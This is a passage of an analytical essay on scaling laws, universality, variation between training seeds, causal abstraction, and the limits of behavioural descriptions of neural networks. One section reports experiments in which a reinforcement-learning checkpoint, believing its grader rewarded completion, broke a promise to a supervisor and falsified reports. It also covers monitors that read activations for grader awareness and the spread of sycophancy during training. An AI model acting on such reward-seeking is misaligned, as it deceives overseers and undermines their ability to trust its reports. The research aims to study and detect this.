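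Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data without an RG. They consider language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The derivation has four steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens becomes weaker as the distance $n$ between them grows, roughly as $n^{-q}$.
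2. In a text of $D$ tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of size about $D^{-1/2}$. A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than this, which limits the useful context to a length of about $n^*\propto D^{1/(2q)}$.
3. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Even for a perfect predictor, some uncertainty remains, and it approaches its minimum as $n^{-p}$.
4. If a model makes nearly full use of the context up to length $n^*$, its loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to

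$$\left(n^*\right)^{-p}\propto D^{-p/(2q)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty exponent $p$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $q$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted scaling exponent $p/(2q)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
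| Effect of ten times more data on the excess loss | falls by 35% | falls by 28% |

The predicted exponents agree with the loss curves of models trained from scratch for the study. The theory also predicts that the losses for different context lengths fall on one curve after rescaling. They approximately do in both collections, although for one type of model the curves line up better with a value of $q$ below the measured range.

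The exponents $p$ and $q$ are meant to be properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measure $q$ directly by counting tokens, but they obtain $p$ from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. The prediction therefore uses some information from the networks whose behaviour it explains. Still, several kinds of model, including some that are not transformers (the standard architecture for language models), give consistent values of $p$, which is good evidence that $p$ describes the text.

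The argument that architecture does not matter depends mostly on the fourth step, which is an assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks. They support it for deep ones by checking that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the losses of one type of model approach their limits faster than the overall scaling law. They conjecture that many deep architectures form a universality class, with the same exponents on a given text but different prefactors. Their experiments reach useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000.

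The text plays a role here like that of dimension in critical phenomena. The exponent depends on the text but not, within limits that nobody has yet worked out, on the architecture. Dimension takes only a few values and symmetry types are easy to list, but the exponents of texts can vary continuously, so one has to measure them for each new collection.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a weaker result about performance, but from fewer assumptions about the network. It starts from Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. From this it derives how the number of different words grows with the length of a text, then how uncertainty about the next word falls, and finally bounds on how fast performance can improve. These bounds do not depend on a particular architecture, so the paper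 derives the irrelevance of architecture to the bounds. But two networks can satisfy the same bound and still have different scaling exponents.

### One training curve for models of different sizes

Scaling laws usually describe the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole course of training. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in coded images and the next move in chess games, and simpler seven-layer networks on an artificial task. Within each series, they varied the width and trained each model for close to the time that makes the best use of computing power.

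Qiu and colleagues then subtracted the estimated minimum loss from each curve, divided the remainder by its value at the end of training, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes in a series coincided almost exactly. When the size of the training steps shrank to zero towards the end, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than the original curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. This closer agreement, which they call supercollapse, lasted for up to the final half of training.

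The comparison with noise is less surprising than it sounds, because dividing each curve by its own final loss makes every curve end at 1 and removes any error that lasts until the end of the run. If the random errors at two times have equal variance and correlation $c$, their difference has $2(1-c)$ times the variance of either one. Rescaling therefore reduces the noise whenever $c$ is above 1/2, and it more than halves the typical error when $c=0.9$. The correlation is high because the smaller steps late in training add little new noise. Qiu and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

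The agreement between sizes still needs an explanation of its own. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters has, after training on $D$ tokens, a loss of

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+D^{-m}+N^{-v}$$

in suitable units. Computing cost is proportional to $DN$. Minimizing the loss at a fixed cost gives $mD^{-m}=vN^{-v}$, so the two terms keep a constant ratio $r=v/m$ as the model grows. After a fraction $x$ of training, the rescaled loss is

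$$\frac{(xD)^{-m}+N^{-v}}{D^{-m}+N^{-v}}=\frac{r\,x^{-m}+1}{r+1}$$

and $N$ has disappeared. If $m=v=0.3$, for example, every model has about 1.5 times its final excess loss when a tenth of its training is complete. This formula describes training with a constant step size. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues use a simple model of the noise to argue that a schedule distorts the curve in nearly the same way at every size.

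The collapse is easy to disrupt, which makes it a useful test. In the chess series, the best length of training grew as model size to the power 1.02, and using an exponent of 1.2 instead disrupted the collapse. In the seven-layer networks, keeping the learning rate (the size of the training steps) the same at every width instead of using μP also disrupted it, even among small models with almost identical final losses.

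This looks like Guggenheim's curve, because each system's measurements are expressed in units taken from that system. But Guggenheim's fluids consisted of different molecules, while the models in one of Qiu's series have the same design and data and differ mainly in size. Each step-size schedule also has its own curve. The series is more like a set of simulations of one type of magnet on lattices of different widths, whose results also fall on one curve when rescaled. Runs with different random seeds do differ in their small-scale details, but a test of the kind of universality Guggenheim plotted would also have to compare architectures.

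The derivation also takes the power laws as given, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest starting from the collapse instead and looking for principles that explain both it and the power laws, as Wilson's RG did in physics. Van der Waals's theory is a reason for caution, because it accounts for a collapse but has the wrong exponent. The current derivation of the irrelevance of model size assumes a formula for the loss that is based on observation.

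### Accounting for traits during reinforcement learning

The results so far concern signal strength or total loss, but many questions about language models concern particular traits, such as a tendency to agree with the user. Such traits can change during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to make high-reward outputs more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for this change that holds for any model and any reward.

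Let $s$ be a score for how strongly an output shows a trait, and let $\omega$ be the probability of that output after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ over the old outputs is 1. If the score of a given output stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T=\langle\omega s\rangle-\langle s\rangle=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these answers 1.5 times as probable. The covariance is $0.2\times1.5-0.2=0.1$, so the share of flattering answers rises to 30 per cent. A trait that isn't rewarded can also spread if it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. If the score can change, as it might when researchers measure a trait inside the network, the equation has a second term. Biologists call the full equation the Price equation, after George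 Price, who used it in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The covariances, summed over 100 training steps, closely matched the measured change.

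The equation holds for any model architecture because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so its generality is not an example of universality. It would hold even if every architecture acquired different traits. It also does not forecast a training step, since calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities both before and after the step. Biologists face the same limitation, because knowing how a trait changed in one generation does not determine how it will change in the next. Forecasting requires a further theory of how the covariance develops.

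Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures during RL make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The purpose is to explain why undesirable traits spread using measurements instead of qualitative arguments, so that developers can change the training that causes them. Measuring a pressure can identify a cause in one training run, but it doesn't establish whether the same pressure has the same effect in another model.

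The blog post *Physics of RL* attempts a forecast. It uses a toy model to study when RL favours reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward, over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking, and enough variety makes it dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of variety against the initial probability of reward-seeking, so the variety required approximately follows a power law. This power law is derived for the toy model, and applying it to real language models requires a reason to think that the details the toy model omits do not change the boundary.

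## Whether behavioural descriptions of networks can do without mechanisms

A behavioural description of a network is a generalization about its outputs or performance that does not mention its internal computation, such as "this model agrees with users even when they are wrong". A mechanistic explanation refers to the network's internal parts and what they compute. Someone who accepts Batterman's view of fluids and magnets might defend behavioural descriptions in a similar way:

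1. Some behaviours are stable, meaning that they appear in networks with different architectures, random seeds and training details.
2. If a behaviour is stable, the internal details in which those networks differ make no difference to it.
3. A description of a behaviour can omit details that make no difference to it.

The conclusion of this transfer argument is that a description of a stable behaviour need not be grounded in a mechanism. No author seems to have published the argument in quite this form, but several have defended or attacked its parts.

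AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to the universality argument's conclusion. It points out that meteorologists do not track single molecules, and recommends that researchers likewise study AI systems from the top down. But the method it favours, representation engineering, still depends on internal evidence, because it reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The paper also warns that short explanations of a network leave out the unusual cases where risks often arise, an objection that applies equally to short behavioural descriptions.

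*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) appeals directly to universality, though its subject is brains. It holds that physicists can describe a system's large-scale behaviour without getting the small-scale details right if they assign the system to the correct universality class, a condition that the transfer argument leaves out.

On the other side, Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should uncover a trained system's functional organization because safety requires understanding how the system works as a whole. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly argues from multiple realizability that a model that matches human behaviour may not explain it, because two systems can produce similar outputs by different computations.

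### Using a regularity before anyone can explain it

The history of critical phenomena gives the transfer argument some support. For decades before the RG explained Guggenheim's curve, anyone who knew a new fluid's critical temperature and density could have used his formula to predict that, 5 per cent below the critical temperature, its liquid and vapour would differ in density by about 1.29 times the critical density. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) adds that physicists had some success calculating critical exponents long before the RG. They could establish that a pattern was stable, and use it, without knowing why it was stable.

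For water, however, the prediction is wrong. In steam tables, the difference is about 1.58 times the critical density, over 20 per cent more than the formula gives. The exponent and the factor 7/2 looked equally stable in Guggenheim's data. The RG later explained why water should share the exponent of other fluids near the critical point but need not share the factor. An explanation can therefore identify which parts of an observed pattern will extend to new cases.

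Testing can still provide guarantees of its own. If a network makes no errors on $n$ randomly chosen cases, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The exact formula also applies to training runs. If ten runs with different random seeds all show a behaviour, up to 26 per cent of all such runs might still lack it, and if only three runs do, up to 63 per cent might. These guarantees require no knowledge of mechanisms, but they assume that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones.

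### Runs that match on one test and differ on another

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither follows from the other, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

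According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that did relatively well used syntax, while the others relied on something close to comparing which words appeared. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so blending the weights of a network from each group gives a worse network. If trained networks have anything like universality classes, networks with the same architecture and data can evidently fall into different ones.

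Alexander D'Amour and co-authors later called the general problem underspecification. Many predictors can do equally well on the standard test, and the training procedure does not determine which one a run will produce.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports an extreme case in speech recognition. Six training runs of one system, each with a different random seed, had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on recordings like those used in training. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar recordings had the highest error rate. All six runs began from the same weights and differed only in the order of the training data and in which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

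Some apparent variation between training runs comes from the limited size of tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over all examples of the same kind. The squares of these numbers imply that about 93 per cent of the variance came from the particular examples in the test. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

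Stable accuracy can also conceal differences in individual answers. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa:

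$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. By the end of training $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If the runs choose each of four options equally often, $p_e$ is 1/4, so two runs agree on only about 62 per cent of the questions. A new run's score is therefore much easier to predict than its answers.

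Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five seeds of each of these models assign to the next token. Early in training, while the models were learning little more than how common each word is, the seeds' predictions became more alike. Then the models began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, although their losses kept falling.

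Models can improve while becoming less alike. Suppose two models at first both give the right word a probability of 10 per cent in each of two contexts. Later, one gives it 90 per cent in the first context and still 10 per cent in the second, and the other does the reverse. Each model's average loss falls from 2.3 to 1.2, but their probabilities now differ in both contexts.

Later in training the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds were most alike on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They ended training further apart on rare words than they had started.

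The stability of grammar in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) fits this pattern. The paper compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap was above 0.16 in only about a tenth of the combinations. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be ones the models had learned less well. The overall pattern is clear, though three seeds are too few to rule out failures for any single phenomenon.

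Other abilities appear in some runs and not in others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that performance on some tasks is bimodal across seeds. Suppose 40 per cent of runs answer every question correctly and the rest guess among four options. The average accuracy is 55 per cent, but each run scores either 100 per cent or about 25 per cent. If the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size, the average rises smoothly even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. The average magnetization of the crude cold magnet in zero field is misleading in the same way.

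### Different algorithms for the same sum

Small networks trained on arithmetic make it easier to see how different computations can give the same answers. In addition modulo 59, one adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. A network can represent a number $a$ as a point on a circle at angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and co-authors found that trained networks use at least two algorithms based on this representation.

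The algorithm they call the clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the right answer. The algorithm they call the pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\;\sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}2,\;\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\Big)$$

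From the midpoint it obtains the score

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right answer still has the highest score, but the scores shrink when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For $k=1$ and $a-b=29$, the factor multiplying the scores is only 0.027. A network can compensate by combining several values of $k$, and networks of both kinds can reach perfect accuracy. A description of their answers can therefore ignore the algorithm, but it has to be included to describe how confident they are or which sums go wrong first when someone adds noise to the activations.

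Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, as in modular addition. They concluded that the networks share a general algorithm, which represents the elements as matrices, but that the choice of matrices varies with the random seed. Dashiell Stander and co-authors then found a different algorithm, based on subgroups, in networks trained on permutations. Researchers have disagreed about what the networks have in common even in these small cases.

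Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) compared networks that draw nearly identical pictures. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose users bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Others learned to copy those images through ordinary training. Changing one weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth opens, whereas similar changes in an ordinarily trained network mostly distorted the image. The researchers call the disorganized structure inside the ordinarily trained networks a fractured entangled representation. They suspect that large models also contain such representations and learn less well because of them, but this experiment does not establish that.

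The difference does not matter if we only want to describe what these networks draw, but it does if the description must also cover what happens after further training or other changes to the weights. Developers make such changes to language models all the time.

### When the grader and the developer want different things

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically.

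To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which imply that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another set of documents reverses these preferences.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

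In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete a coding job. The models tested were an early and a late checkpoint from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
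|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, a scale on which small changes in rates near 0 or 100 per cent still show. The gap also grew in a task that gives the model a reason to falsify reports. On neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, it grew clearly in two of the four main tests, but the other two gave mixed evidence.

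Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. Small gaps are therefore hard to interpret, but the late checkpoint's gap on the promise task is very large.

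If developers had tested the late checkpoint only when it believed the grader rewards honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time. They might then have described it as honest, but that description would have failed once the model's beliefs about the grader changed. This case is a counterexample to the transfer argument's second premise if stability means only that a behaviour appears in all the usual tests.

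Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to its beliefs about the grader, and they measure it from outputs. Their experiment therefore does not show that one has to look inside a model to discover reward-seeking. They did have to change the weights to instil the beliefs, because a model that reads about the grader's preferences in a prompt may recognize that it is being tested. Their result is thus a stronger objection to relying on standard tests than to behavioural science itself.

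### Which differences grow

A simple model shows why this kind of difference can stay hidden. In a situation $x$, let $d(x)$ measure how strongly the developers' wishes favour an action, and $g(x)$ how strongly the grader's rewards favour it. Suppose the model acts on the combination

$$S(x)=d(x)+v\,\big[g(x)-d(x)\big]$$

where $v$ is 0 for a model that follows its developers and 1 for a pure reward-seeker. Whenever $g$ equals $d$, the term in $v$ disappears, so tests in such situations reveal nothing about $v$. The more the grader and the developers disagree, the more $v$ affects the action. If they disagree even occasionally during training, reward favours a larger $v$, which may be why the o3 checkpoints drifted towards the grader.

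In this respect $v$ resembles a relevant parameter, such as the slight anisotropy favouring one axis that makes some magnets switch to Ising exponents close to their critical temperature. The effect of this anisotropy grows roughly as $|t|^{-1.25}$, where $t$ is the reduced temperature, so an anisotropy of one part in a thousand becomes dominant at $|t|$ of about 0.004, ignoring factors of order one.

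Physicists can make this estimate because they know the exponent with which the preference grows. No one has a corresponding rule for how much $v$ will matter in an unfamiliar situation. Moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations is not a form of coarse-graining, and there is no reason to expect a single exponent to describe it.

Other differences between networks remain small because training suppresses them. Suppose a difference of size $\delta$ affects the outputs on a fraction $q$ of the training examples. Near its minimum $L_0$, the loss is then roughly

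$$L\approx L_0+\tfrac12\,q\,c\,\delta^2$$

where $c$ measures how costly the difference is when it matters. If training ends with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, $\delta$ can be as large as $\sqrt{2\epsilon/qc}$. Differences that matter 100 times less often can therefore be 10 times as large, and nothing limits differences that never affect a training example.

This estimate ignores the possibility that training favours some low-loss networks over others. But it fits the finding that runs with different seeds agree more on frequent words than on rare ones, and it would explain why basic grammar, which matters in almost every sentence, is so stable. Overall accuracy is stable partly for a different reason, because a run's extra successes on some questions tend to offset its extra mistakes on others.

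### Do networks converge on the same representations?

If different networks learned the same internal representations, we would have better reason to expect them to behave alike on new inputs. Simon and colleagues review evidence that this happens to some extent. Representations can be similar across seeds, widths and architectures, and even between language models and image models. The similarity tends to increase as models become larger and more capable. Image generators with different architectures can also produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. One proposed explanation is that all these networks learn the same structure in the data.

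But Simon and colleagues add that the range and extent of the convergence are not fully known, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Suppose the activations of two networks vary in the same way along directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance, but only one network represents what the grader wants, and does so in the remaining 1 per cent. A measure that weights directions by their variance would score the networks as 99 per cent similar, even though the remaining 1 per cent could determine whether a model keeps its promise.

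*PolyPythias* provides empirical evidence that similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. By this measure, representations were stable across seeds, but the same models agreed only moderately on individual answers. Even where convergent representations do support a behavioural generalization, the evidence of convergence comes from inside the networks, so it cannot show that internal evidence is unnecessary.

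### Causal abstraction as a test

The transfer argument requires something like Woodward's conditional irrelevance. Once we fix the high-level variables, further changes inside the network should make no difference to the behaviour. Causal abstraction offers a way to test this. A researcher proposes a high-level algorithm and an alignment map that connects its variables with the network's activations. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on either one has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this idea to analyse what it means to explain a system by the computation it performs.

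Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply the test to a small network that receives four items and decides whether

$$(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$$

is true. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the results. To test it, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on an input in which both pairs match, so that the answer is "true".
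2. Run it on another input, in which the left pair does not match, and record the part of the activations that the map assigns to the variable "the left pair matches".
3. Repeat the original run with that part of the activations replaced by the recorded values. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "false".

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer. A high score seems to show that the algorithm's variables capture what matters in the activations.

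Sutter and colleagues prove that this conclusion does not follow if any alignment map is allowed. Under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network that solves a task onto any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has a state that produces it. A powerful enough map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by calculating from the activations what the algorithm would do and setting new activations that produce that answer.

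If we put no limits on the macro-variables $G$, Woodward's condition, $F(y)=f(G(y))$, has the same loophole, because we can choose $F$ itself as $G$ and the condition holds trivially. In a block-spin calculation, we fix the rule for forming blocks before looking at where the flow goes, whereas we find an alignment map by searching for agreement with the algorithm.

The problem also arises in practice. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 per cent accuracy on the matching task with networks whose weights were still random, and 100 per cent with untrained language models on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only when the language model was fully trained. The proof does not guarantee that a flexible non-linear map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, so one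 should ask how simple the map is and how well it generalizes.

Requiring linear maps makes the test informative again, but it relies on networks storing information linearly, which they don't always do. It also doesn't rule out every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

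Even when a network genuinely matches an algorithm, the match can leave open which mechanism the network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can align in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network a variable is represented. To show that, one must also assign each variable a separate part of the network.

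Causal abstraction can therefore support a high-level description if researchers restrict the map in advance and test it on new inputs. But the test involves intervening on activations, so a description that passes has some mechanistic grounding.

### What behavioural evidence supports, and what mechanisms add

The transfer argument works best for average performance, including scaling laws for the loss, and for behaviour that training often constrains, such as common grammatical patterns. Repeated runs can establish these regularities for a given range of models and data, and researchers can then use them as engineers use a measured viscosity. If only some runs acquire an ability, the description has to state what share of them do, because the average score doesn't describe any individual run.

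Claims about honesty, or about what a model will do without oversight, have much narrower support. The usual tests justify them only for situations where the model's possible aims would lead to different actions, and only if the tests included those differences. Contrastive experiments widen this range, but only to the conflicts that researchers think to create. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

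Sullivan (2022) argues that when neural networks are used to understand the world, the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, not the model's opacity. The same standard is reasonable for behavioural descriptions. Ignorance of the mechanism is not a defect if there is good evidence that the tested situations resemble those in which people will use the network.

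*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some abilities of the Pythia models appear suddenly when a training run learns certain attention patterns, which control which parts of the text a model uses. Behavioural tests can measure how many runs acquire an ability, but mechanistic evidence about these patterns helps explain why one run acquires it and another does not.

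Internal evidence might also reveal a tendency before anything triggers it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Suppression provides better evidence than detection alone, because a model could represent the grader without the representation affecting its behaviour.

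These methods have a mixed record. AI Frontiers notes that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. When a mechanistic finding and a well-designed behavioural test disagree, there is no general reason to favour the mechanistic one. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats the two approaches as complementary, since both can help identify the algorithm a model uses. Simon and colleagues similarly compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, and expect all three levels of study to be necessary.

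The most useful mechanistic result for the transfer argument would be a proof that the omitted details cannot matter much. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes looking for guarantees that, once we fix a coarse description of the network, no change confined to the neglected features can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Each guarantee would apply to a particular behaviour, because a feature that is irrelevant to grammar may be relevant to honesty. With such a bound, developers could leave the neglected features out of their descriptions even in untested situations, as long as the conditions of the proof held. According to the paper, rigorous versions are likely to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions.
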